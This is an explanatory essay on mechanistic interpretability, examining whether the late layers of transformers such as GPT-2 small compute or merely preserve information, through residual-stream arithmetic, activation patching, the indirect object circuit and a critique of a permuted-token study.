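# Telling computation from storage in the late layers of transformers

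## What would it mean for a layer to compute, or only to store?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models such as GPT-2, Llama and Claude. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. The input passes through a stack of layers to produce these scores, with twelve layers in the smallest GPT-2 and many more in larger models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal activity produces its outputs, often divide this stack by function. They commonly say that some of the late layers, roughly the last third, help compute the answer while others only preserve what earlier layers computed. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a version of this claim, in which the outer layers at both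 ends of the stack "primarily preserve and route information" and the middle ones transform it.

"Preserve" has at least three meanings here, and a layer can satisfy one while failing another, so whether such a claim is true depends a good deal on which meaning is intended. The difference becomes clear only in the arithmetic of a single layer.

### The arithmetic of a layer

The model keeps one vector, the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another by adding vectors to it. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network within the model) works on each position separately.

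In the pre-norm design, which is the usual one in modern models according to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each block receives a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size. If hₗ is the state of the stream before layer l, then the layer consists of four steps, here in the form that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give them:

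aₗ = Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ))

h′ₗ = hₗ + aₗ

mₗ = MLPₗ(Norm(h′ₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = h′ₗ + mₗ

The *layer update* is everything the layer adds to the state: uₗ = aₗ + mₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ. Each layer only adds to the state, so the state after the last layer, H, is the input token's vector plus all the updates. To get the logits, the model normalises H and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token.

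Most studies follow two logits rather than the whole vocabulary. Take the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary" and the tempting wrong one is "John", so the *logit difference* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Subtracting the "John" column of the unembedding matrix from the "Mary" column, and folding in the fixed weights of the final normalisation, gives a single vector d, the *readout direction*. The logit difference is then

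LD = (d · H) / r(H) + c

where r(H) is the size by which the final normalisation divides and c is a constant, which is zero in models whose normalisation has no bias term. Because H is a sum, d · H is a sum too, and each component has its own share in it (researchers call the calculation of these shares direct logit attribution). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probabilities largely for this reason. It is nearly linear in the stream, whereas the same +2 on a logit can add one percentage point of probability or forty, depending on where it started.

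Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave normalisation out of the layer equations in *Understanding AI from the Inside* because, for a fixed input, it amounts to little more than a rescaling that reweights all the contributions. This is reasonable for a fixed input but less safe when an experimenter removes a layer, because the removal changes the size of H and therefore the normalisation divisor r(H).

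### Patching, in two directions

Activation patching is the main causal tool in this area. An experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the John and Mary sentence above as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". Nanda runs the clean prompt and saves the residual stream at every layer and position. He then runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites the stream at one layer and position with the saved clean vector, and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

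*Recovery* puts the result on a common scale. In the normalisation that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use,

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the clean run has a logit difference of 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run 1.5, recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Intermediate values need care because, in a symmetric pair like this one, a patch that broke the model and left all logits equal would give a logit difference of 0 and so a recovery of 0.5, as Nanda points out.

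Some of the values are also fixed by construction. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the second name, so patching that position must give a recovery of 1. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the final position alone, so patching there must also give 1. Only the values in between are informative, and they show where a piece of information sits but not what the model does with it. Nanda gives two mechanisms that would produce the same results. The model could detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and send that fact to the final position, or it could send the name itself and do the comparison at the end. The late layers have less left to compute in the first case.

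An experimenter can also patch the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call clean-into-corrupted patching *denoising* and say that it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Corrupted-into-clean patching is *noising*, and it tests whether the activation is necessary. (*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, uses the same terms and defaults to noising.) The two tests can give different results. Suppose component C produces the answer only if components A and B are both right. Copying a clean A into the corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, because B is still wrong, while copying a corrupted A into the clean run destroys it. If C needs only one of the two, a clean A is enough to restore the answer, and a corrupted A does no damage because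 B is still right.

Patching has two limits that matter for late layers. First, a late layer's activation from the clean run already contains the effects of all the clean layers before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Denoising the neuron alone fully restores the answer, even though the circuit also needs the head. High recovery from patching a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the computation happened there. Second, patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If one sentence is about Angela Merkel's country and the other about Joe Biden's, patching will find the components that handle the person but miss those that determine that the answer should be a country, so a late layer that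 did the latter would appear inactive.

### Two things people call storage

"Storage" in a language model can mean knowledge in the weights, which are set in training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Ferrando and colleagues explain the common picture of an MLP block as a key-value memory, in which each neuron responds to an input pattern (the key) and adds an output vector (the value) to the residual stream in proportion to its response. "Storage" can also mean information in the activations of one run, which is gone when the run ends. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) combines the two meanings, with the residual stream as a workspace where information accumulates and the weights as the source from which the model retrieves associations such as *plays basketball*.

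Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, tested the two kinds of memory separately in four small models. They either gave the models 50 examples involving invented words as context, with the weights fixed, or trained the models on the examples for a few rounds and then removed the examples. All four models answered every question about facts in the examples correctly from context, but none got above 5% with only the altered weights. This is little evidence about facts from pretraining, which models do recall from their weights, but it shows that the two stores can behave very differently with identical content. Patching can also locate the position in the context that the model's answer depends on. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested this with prompts like "My dog's name is Pepper",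 followed by a question about the name. In two small Qwen models, patching the stream at "Pepper" recovered the whole difference between the true name and a substitute, while patching it at "dog" in the question recovered none.

Confusing the two senses has had practical consequences. Researchers had used causal tracing, a form of denoising in which the corrupted run has random noise on the subject of the sentence, to choose which MLP weights to edit when changing a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this practice on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing measures where a run carries the information, which turned out to be nearly useless for deciding which weights to change.

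The claim that a late layer only stores is about information in the stream during a run, rather than information in the layer's weights. An MLP block that retrieves a fact stored in its weights is computing in this sense, because it adds something to the stream that was not there before.

### Three meanings of "only preserves"

A researcher who says that a layer only preserves the answer may mean any of the following.

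1. The layer's update is small compared with the state it joins.
2. The update does not move the state along the readout direction, so d · uₗ is zero or close to it.
3. Replacing the layer with the identity, so that hₗ₊₁ = hₗ, leaves the model's output unchanged.

A two-dimensional stream is enough to separate them. Ignoring normalisation for now, suppose the state before the layer is (1, 100) and the first coordinate is the readout direction, so the logit difference is 1 and the model gives the right answer. The table shows four possible layers, two of them followed by a later layer that responds to the result.

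| Layer update | What a later layer does | Small update? | No movement along readout? | Identity leaves output unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | nothing | yes | no | no |
| (0, 100) | nothing | no | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | subtracts from the first coordinate twice the amount by which the second exceeds 100 | yes | yes | no |
| (50, 0) | subtracts from the first coordinate the amount by which it exceeds 1 | no | no | yes |

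The first layer makes a change about 2% as long as the state and flips the answer. The second doubles the length of the state without changing the logit difference. The third layer's role is hard to read from its update, which is tiny and exactly perpendicular to the readout direction. The update seems unimportant by both size and direction, yet it causes the model to get the answer wrong. With it, the later layer turns (1, 101) into (−1, 101); without it, the later layer would have left (1, 100) unchanged. In the last row, a large push towards the right answer makes no difference to the output because the later layer cancels all of it.

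Restoring the final normalisation changes the second row. The update (0, 100) still adds nothing along the readout direction, but it doubles the vector's length, so the normalisation divides by twice as much and the logit difference halves. So even with no later layer to respond, meaning 2 does not quite guarantee meaning 3.

The third row may look contrived, but what it depends on is ordinary. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, write each layer as f(h) = h + g(h) and measure how far an earlier layer i changes what a later layer j adds:

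δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

If δ is zero, layer j adds the same vector with or without layer i's update. Across seven models from three families, the average size of δ for neighbouring layers was between 0.52 and 0.80 times the size of the later layer's own update at the end of pretraining, up from 0.30 to 0.43 at the earliest checkpoints. These averages cover all depths of each model, so they don't show how strongly the late layers in particular depend on one another. But they make it unsafe to assume that a layer matters only through its direct effect on the logits.

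Meaning 3 comes closest to what most people want to know, but it holds only for the prompts in the test. Also, as the last row shows, the output can be unchanged even when the layer did a great deal.

### Why preservation needs no work

In all four rows the state (1, 100) reaches the next layer whatever the update is, because the layer adds to it instead of replacing it. This is the *skip connection*, which its inventors introduced to make very deep networks trainable. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, explains that an ordinary layer may be unable to represent the identity function exactly, whereas a layer with a skip connection becomes the identity when the weights and bias of its last step are zero. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) analyzes connections that multiply the old state by a factor instead of passing it on unchanged. The factors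 compound, so at 0.9 per layer only about 12% of a signal would remain after twenty layers, while a factor of exactly 1 would preserve all of it.

A layer therefore preserves information by default, even while it computes something else. When a late layer's state still contains the answer that an earlier layer found, the residual addition is enough to explain this, so the answer's presence doesn't show whether the late layer contributed anything. For example, the model in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has two residual streams. In the middle layers, the attention and MLP blocks read almost entirely from one stream and write back to the same one. The other stream is little used there, but it still holds useful information from the early layers when the late layers start using it again.

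However, a later layer can erase what an earlier one wrote. If one layer has added a vector v, a later layer can remove it by adding −v. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it says that the additive structure "ensures" that information survives across depth. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of erasure in some MLP neurons whose output weights point almost directly opposite to their input weights, so that the neuron detects a direction and subtracts it. They suggested that such neurons clear space in the stream for other information. A layer that does this is active, even though its contribution to whatever it removes is negative.

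## What do patching and attribution say about the late layers of GPT-2 small?

Patching and attribution seem to contradict each other in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentence, a standard test case for both methods. Attribution makes layer 9 the largest contributor to the right answer, while patching suggests that the model has finished before layer 9 starts. Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, obtained both results and concluded that the last three layers only preserve what the earlier ones computed. That conclusion can be checked against earlier research, which had worked out in some detail what those layers do on this task.

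### The indirect object circuit

The layers of GPT-2 small are numbered 0 to 11, and each attention block has twelve heads. A head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. The heads' outputs add up, so researchers can study each head separately. "Head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how these heads solve the task, called indirect object identification. The indirect object is the person who receives the bag, and the subject is the giver. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object's name a higher logit than the subject's 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56.

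To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a refinement of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and held the other heads at their original outputs so the change could reach only one chosen destination. When the destination is the logits, this measures the head's direct effect on the answer. They then looked for the heads that feed into the ones they had found, and repeated this back to the early layers. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

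| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | signal the same thing, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token | fetch the repeat signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
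| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | the last token | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last token | take over if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the name movers is quite direct. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the same test with the sign of the output reversed gives 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

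The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) determine which name gets copied. They carry two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about the identity of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from altered sentences, so that either signal could point the wrong way. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and t is the same for the name signal, or 0 if the name is unrelated. With both signals inverted the measured logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, because the name movers now copied "John". So by the end of layer 8 the last position has the information about which name to avoid, but it is mostly the heads of layers 9 and 10 that write the answer.

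The late heads also compensate for one another. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. The backup heads took over, and head 10.7, which normally reduces the logit difference, began to increase it. In a separate test, they ablated every head outside the circuit. Removing both negative heads from the circuit then gave a logit difference of 4.07, compared with 3.13 or 3.27 when they removed only one.

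Later work with other methods supports these findings. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) recovered the same three name movers and two negative name movers. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used only the weights and found 21 more heads in GPT-2 small that copy names, six of which are backup heads in the original circuit.

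The circuit is incomplete, though. It achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference and leaves out the MLP blocks. Removing any single MLP block after the first has little effect on the task, but removing all of them lowers the logit difference to −1.1. So a late MLP block that has little effect when removed alone may still matter as part of a group.

### Three measurements on eight prompts

Florencio and Barton tested whether a lightweight privacy technique, scrambling the token numbers a model receives, also hides how the model works. They compared standard GPT-2 small with a scrambled version on eight prompts. These were four sentences, each in two variants so that either name could be the right answer. They measured the logit difference and scored patches by recovery.

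They don't give the underlying logit differences, but *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, an earlier tutorial for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, gives them for almost the same prompts. The logit difference averages 3.55 in the clean runs and −3.55 in the corrupted runs, so full recovery means a change of 7.1. The tutorial uses only eight prompts, and they vary widely, from 1.72 to 5.77.

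For the standard model, Florencio and Barton report three results.

The first is direct logit attribution by layer, at the last token. Contributions are small in layers 1 to 6, become meaningful at layer 7, and are by far the largest at layer 9. Layers 10 and 11 contribute negatively. Most of this comes from four heads in the table above, with positive contributions from 9.6 and 9.9 and negative ones from 10.7 and 11.10.

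Florencio and Barton next patched the residual stream at the start of each layer, one position at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the second name restores the answer. Between layers 6 and 8, the effect moves to the last token, then stays nearly constant. They infer that the relevant computation is over by layer 8, "after which information is merely preserved", and compare the later layers to memory buffers.

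Finally, they patched the output of each attention and MLP block separately. The attention blocks in layers 7, 8 and 9 had mostly positive effects, while those in layers 10 and 11 had negative effects or none. Only the first MLP block mattered much, as it does on most tasks in GPT-2 small. TransformerLens suggests that this block works as an extension of the token embedding, which would explain why patching it has an effect at the one position where the prompts differ.

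### Why layer 9 is a puzzle

Attribution measures how much each layer moves the residual stream along the logit difference axis, and in Florencio and Barton's figures, layer 9 moves it more than any other layer. This doesn't fit their conclusion that layers 9 to 11 "do not materially change the residual stream's direction along the logit difference axis".

The block-by-block results support the same conclusion. Patching the attention output of layer 9 puts only what that layer's attention adds into the corrupted run. Florencio and Barton found that this patch had a positive effect. It would have had no effect if layer 9 had passed on what it received without adding anything about the names.

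That leaves the residual-stream result as the only support for preservation. But a patch at the start of layer 9 contains what layers 0 to 8 produced, and layers 9 to 11 can still turn that into an answer. The TransformerLens notebook also reads the logit difference directly from the stream after each layer. By this measure, the model can't do the task at all before layer 7, nearly all of its performance comes from the attention block of layer 9, and performance then declines. So just before layer 9, a patch restores almost the whole answer even though the stream barely favours "Mary". Florencio and Barton read this patching pattern as preservation, but the notebook concludes from the same pattern that the late layers matter for their direct effects on the logits.

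Layers 10 and 11 don't look like buffers either, since a buffer would not work against the answer. Florencio and Barton suggest that these layers introduce confusion, or that their negative heads reflect overfitting, but none of their measurements tests either explanation. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads hedge against confident mistakes. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit oppose the earlier signal in proportion to its strength.

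The layer totals also hide heads with opposite effects. Layer 10 contains a name mover, 10.0, but the layer's total is negative because 10.7 outweighs it. By TransformerLens' estimate, 10.7 alone makes the wrong name seven times more likely, or about −1.9 on the logit difference. Patching single heads can also miss positive heads. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Using the logit difference, they detected both negative name movers but only one of the three positive ones.

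### The model with permuted tokens

For comparison, Florencio and Barton randomly permuted GPT-2's token numbers once and trained a second model of the same architecture from scratch on the renumbered text. Residual-stream patching still showed the information moving from the second name to the last token, but less sharply, and the effect continued to change in layers 9 to 11. They describe these layers as actively transforming the representation and attribute this extra work to the scrambling, calling it a "representational tax".

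The component results for this model are harder to interpret. The attention blocks of layers 8, 9 and 10 became more important. Their effects were negative at the last token and positive at the second name. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 lost their consistent positive effect, and more of the late heads had negative effects. The first MLP block was again the only important MLP block. Florencio and Barton infer that the model encodes extra information at the second name to compensate for later interference.

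However, there is a basic problem with blaming the permutation for any of this. Renumbering the tokens gives the model the same learning problem. A token's number only determines which row of the embedding matrix the model looks up, and which output score belongs to the token. Take any model θ and move each token's row to its new number, so that the new embedding matrix E′ satisfies E′[π(t)] = E[t] for every token t, where π is the permutation. Do the same for the output weights and call the result θ′. Then for any text z following a context c,

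p_θ(z | c) = p_θ′(π(z) | π(c))

Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, states this as a lemma in a theoretical argument about training on reversed text. "John" has the same vector in both models, just in a different row, so the residual stream is identical at every layer, as are the output probabilities. Every patching result would therefore be identical too.

It also carries over to training. Suppose two models start with the same vector for each token and see the same text in the same order. Their losses are equal, so each token's vector receives the same gradient. AdamW, the optimiser that Florencio and Barton used, updates each weight using only that weight's own gradients and value, and their limit on gradient size depends only on the gradient's total length, which doesn't change when rows are reordered. The two models therefore stay identical, apart from rounding errors. In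 practice the starting vectors will differ, but Florencio and Barton drew them all from the same random distribution, so the permutation amounts to a different random seed. A systematic difference could still come from a bug, such as training code that inserts the end-of-text token under its old number.

The two models also differ in their training data, seeds and amount of training. OpenAI trained the standard one on pages linked from Reddit, while the permuted one learned from 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Florencio and Barton used the standard model's HellaSwag score of 0.2955 as a baseline for deciding when to stop training. HellaSwag tests commonsense reasoning with four options per question, so guessing gives 0.25, and even an exact match would be little evidence of how well the permuted model handles indirect objects.

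The amount of training matters for this task in particular. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that models in the Pythia family go through an early phase of choosing the right name substantially less often than chance. Nothing suggests that the permuted model was still in such a phase, but without its logit differences we can't rule out that it was worse at the task. Being worse at the task could by itself make a patching plot look diffuse. A stray effect of 0.1 on the logit difference appears as a recovery of 0.014 when the clean-corrupted gap is 7.1, but as 0.1 in a weaker model with a gap of 1.

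There is also direct evidence that the seed can change where in the model things happen. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from five different seeds, and smaller models from fifty each, then matched every head to the most similar head in the same layer of the other runs. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5, which is at roughly the same relative depth as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. The last layers were more stable than the middle ones, which counts somewhat against the seed as the whole explanation. But a change in the middle layers can delay what the late layers receive. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that, in the smallest Pythia model, heads that attend to the previous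 token tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. The types of head in the task's circuit can also vary. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), one Pythia model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the other models did.

The permuted model may have learned much the same circuit, but with part of it a layer or so deeper. If so, recovery at the last token would settle later, attention in layer 10 would matter more, and heads 9.6 and 9.9 would have no special role. Florencio and Barton observed most of this. The positive effects at the second name fit too, since a block's output there can influence the answer only if a later attention block carries it to the last token. This explanation is untested, but it doesn't assume that the scrambling imposed an extra burden.

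Their account of the individual heads is also inconsistent. They say that the same heads dominate both models in the attribution results, but heads 9.6 and 9.9 lose their role in the head patching. Finding the same heads would be surprising if the new model was trained from scratch, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even if it had exactly two name movers in layer 9 and one negative head in each of layers 10 and 11, the chance of all four being in the same positions would be 1 in 66 × 12 × 12, or about 1 in 9,500. Either the claim is imprecise or wrong, or the two models were not independent.

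A fair test of the scrambling would compare several models trained with ordinary token numbers to several trained with permuted numbers, all on the same educational text. By the symmetry argument, any difference between the two groups should be no larger than the variation between seeds.

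## Does full recovery from a patch mean that the computation is finished?

Full recovery does not mean that the computation is finished. A patch at the last token of GPT-2 small restores almost the whole answer before layer 9 has run, and Florencio and Barton took this to mean that the model had nothing left to compute. But recovery only measures whether the state at one place holds everything that distinguishes the clean run from the corrupted one, and a state can do that without holding the answer.

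### A model with two layers

Suppose a prompt contains one relevant fact, x, at an early token, and x is +1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. A copying layer copies x to the last token, in a direction that the readout ignores. A writing layer then reads the copy and writes 3x along the readout direction, so the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run.

Suppose we patch the last token's state from the clean run into the corrupted run. A patch before the copying layer has no effect, because the last token's state doesn't depend on x yet, and the layer then copies −1 as usual. A patch between the two layers replaces −1 with +1, so the writing layer writes +3 and recovery is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. A patch after the writing layer brings in the +3 already computed in the clean run, so recovery is again 1.

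The *recovery increment* of a layer is the recovery from a patch just after it minus the recovery from a patch just before it. Here it is 1 for the copying layer and 0 for the writing layer. But the copying layer never changes the logit difference by itself, and without the writing layer the logit difference is 0 on every prompt. Treating increments as shares of the computation would therefore wrongly credit the copying layer with all of it and reduce the writing layer to a buffer.

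By contrast, a model would finish the computation early if its first layer wrote 3x directly onto the readout direction and its second layer did nothing.

| Measurement at the last token | Copy, then write | Write at once |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery before the first layer | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery between the layers | 1 | 1 |
| Recovery after the second layer | 1 | 1 |
| Second layer's direct contribution, clean run | 3 | 0 |
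| Clean logit difference without the second layer | 0 | 3 |

The recovery values are identical, so patching the stream at the last token can't distinguish these two models. Using more prompts of the same kind or noising instead of denoising wouldn't help. The last two rows easily distinguish the models, but they come from attribution and ablation.

### What an increment can detect

As in the toy model, any MLP block at the last token always has a recovery increment of exactly zero, however much it computes. Suppose an experimenter pastes in the last token's clean state just before the MLP block. The block works on each position separately, so it receives its clean input there and adds its clean output. The result is the same state the experimenter would have pasted in just after the block. All other positions hold their corrupted states in both cases, so the two patched runs are identical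 from that point on.

Attention blocks can have a nonzero increment because they read other positions, which still hold states from the corrupted run. This happens only if those states differ from the ones in the clean run. If a head fetches a word from a part of the prompt that both runs share, it will fetch the same word after the patch as in the clean run, so its increment will also be zero.

So a zero increment at the last token means that, on balance, the layer brought in nothing more that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the output. The layer may still have looked up a fact, added two numbers or copied the answer from earlier in the text. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) interpret recovery in this more limited way in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*. They changed one family relation in short stories such as "Michael has a son called John" and patched the original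 states back in. They take full recovery at the last token before the last layer to imply that everything about the changed word has already reached that token, and that no later layer brings in conflicting information from elsewhere. They used a different method to find out when the answer becomes readable.

### Values that hold whatever the layers do

Some recovery values would be the same in any transformer, because from any given layer onward, the output depends only on that layer's states, one for each position. Replacing all of them with the clean states must therefore produce the clean output. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, use this fact to save memory when running models, and they checked it on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. At every layer, replacing all the states with those from an unrelated prompt gave exactly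 the unrelated prompt's output probabilities.

Patching one position must therefore give a recovery of 1 whenever the difference between the prompts can affect the output only through that position. This is why patching the changed token's embedding or the last token's final state always gives 1. Neither result depends on what the model has learned, so a transformer with random weights would also give 1 in both cases, unless its logit difference was the same on both prompts, which would make recovery 0/0.

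The same reasoning shows that some patches must recover nothing. A token can't attend to later tokens, so every token before the changed one has the same state in both runs, and patching it does nothing at any layer. If both prompts end in the same word, patching the last token before the first layer also gives a recovery of 0. The recovery curve at the last token then has to start at 0 and end at 1, whether the model computes until the very end or stops halfway. If the curve reaches 1 early, the information that differs between the prompts reached the last token early.

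Between these extremes, recovery at one position can fall because the information has moved. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) gives an example in which a model must choose the right description after names are swapped. Restoring the clean states at the names alone recovered 0.93 of the original margin at layer 12, 0.56 at layer 16 and nothing by layer 24. Restoring the names, the descriptions and some marker tokens together recovered at least 0.86 at every layer. The information had moved from the names to other tokens in this larger group.

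These fixed values are also an easy way to check the code. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, appended either a right or a wrong one-token answer to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, then patched states from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run. In one of three models, StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was about 1 or higher at every depth, including the first layer. Marín traced this to an indexing fault in the code for this model, which took source states from the wrong depth, so every layer received a nearly final state. Taken at face value, the result would have suggested that the model had finished its computation by the first layer.

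Marín was right to exclude the model, but one of the reasons given is mistaken. In this experiment, a valid patch should recover the answer even from the input to the first layer, which Marín says is impossible. The two runs differ only in the appended token, which comes last, so replacing its state at any layer makes the rest of the run identical to the right-answer run. A correct patch would therefore give exactly 1 at every layer. A value of 1 is not evidence of a fault, though the average of 1.38 on one group of questions is still a clear sign of one.

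By the same argument, the results from the two models Marín kept are the ones that need explaining. Recovery was close to 0 in LLaMA-2 13B and about 0.2 in the middle and late layers of Mistral 7B. Marín took this as a sign that no single layer is responsible for the behaviour. If the runs differ as described, a more likely explanation is that the patch missed the appended token or failed in some other way. A pair of prompts that differ early and end in the same word would have tested the code better, because patching the last token before the first layer would then have to give a recovery of 0. That test would probably have exposed the StableLM fault immediately.

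### What the patch carries into layer 9

In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 correspond to the copying layer, and the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 correspond to the writing layer. The John and Mary prompts differ only in the repeated name. In the clean run, the last token's state at the start of layer 9 carries the signal to avoid "John" but still barely favours "Mary".

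When an experimenter patches this state into the corrupted run, the name movers select a name to copy using the clean run's signal about which name to avoid. The correct name is available to copy because both names appear in both prompts. The first "John" and the first "Mary" also come before the changed word, so their states are identical in the two runs at every layer.

The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it, and the logit difference returns to nearly its clean value. Almost all of the computation that puts "Mary" ahead of "John" happens after the patch.

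This explains why the two measurements only seem to contradict each other. Layer 9 has a large direct contribution because it writes the answer. It has almost no recovery increment because the prompts differ only in which name appears twice, and the last token already had that information from layers 7 and 8. The word that layer 9 fetches, "Mary", does not distinguish the prompts.

A different pair of prompts can test this explanation. The test copies the last token's state from "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave the bag to" into the clean John and Mary run at the start of layer 9. If the state already holds an answer, the model should output "Anna". If it mostly holds an instruction to suppress whichever name came second, the model should suppress "Mary" and output "John", which is wrong in both sentences.

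Wang and colleagues came close to running this test when they swapped the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. In their formula for the resulting logit difference, 2.31p + 0.99t, p is −1 when the position signal is inverted and t is 0 when the name is unrelated. The difference is then about −2.31, so the model should prefer "John". They replaced only those heads' outputs, not the whole state, but an instruction would produce this result.

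### Prompts that separate the question from the answer

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) reports tests of this kind on 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B. Its collection of tasks, ORION, has 15 datasets in which the model must find one item in a context. A typical prompt tells a short story and then asks which city it takes place in. Any question in a dataset can be asked about any context in that dataset, so an experimenter can patch between two prompts that differ in both question and context.

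Suppose the source prompt is a story set in Valencia with a question about the city, and the target prompt is a story about Bob in Paris with a question about the main character's name. After a patch from source to target at the last token, an output of "Bob" means the patch did nothing, "Valencia" means it carried the finished answer, and "Paris" means it carried only the question, which the later layers then applied to the target's story.

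All three outcomes occurred in Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers. Patches before layer 13 left the target's answer unchanged, and patches after layer 27 mostly produced the source's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the source's question about the target's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. It never did this at layer 14 but nearly always did at layer 15. Variengien and Winsor found a similar profile in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task they studied. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in the larger models.

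An ordinary patching experiment would have missed this because clean and corrupted prompts usually share most of their text. If both prompts had used the Paris story and differed only in the question, applying the source's question to the target's story would have given the source's own answer. Recovery would have been close to 1 from layer 15 on, and layers 16 to 27, where the model computes the answer, would have looked like storage.

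Patching may make a model behave in ways it ordinarily wouldn't. To check this, Variengien and Winsor ran the combined prompt, with the target's story followed by the source's question, without a patch. The late components of Pythia-2.8b had similar attention patterns and direct effects in the two cases, with relative differences below 12%. They also used patching to counter misleading text inserted into the stories, which had cut Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5%. Patching in the question from a single trusted prompt, which had a different story, raised accuracy to 97.5%. A patch that carried that prompt's answer could not have done this, because the correct city varied from story to story.

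Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, extended the design to images. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 language layers, on images of a strip of panels. Each panel held a shape and a letter, and they asked the model for the letter inside a named shape. The two runs used different images and questions, and the researchers arranged the panels so that each kind of information a patch could carry would lead to a different letter.

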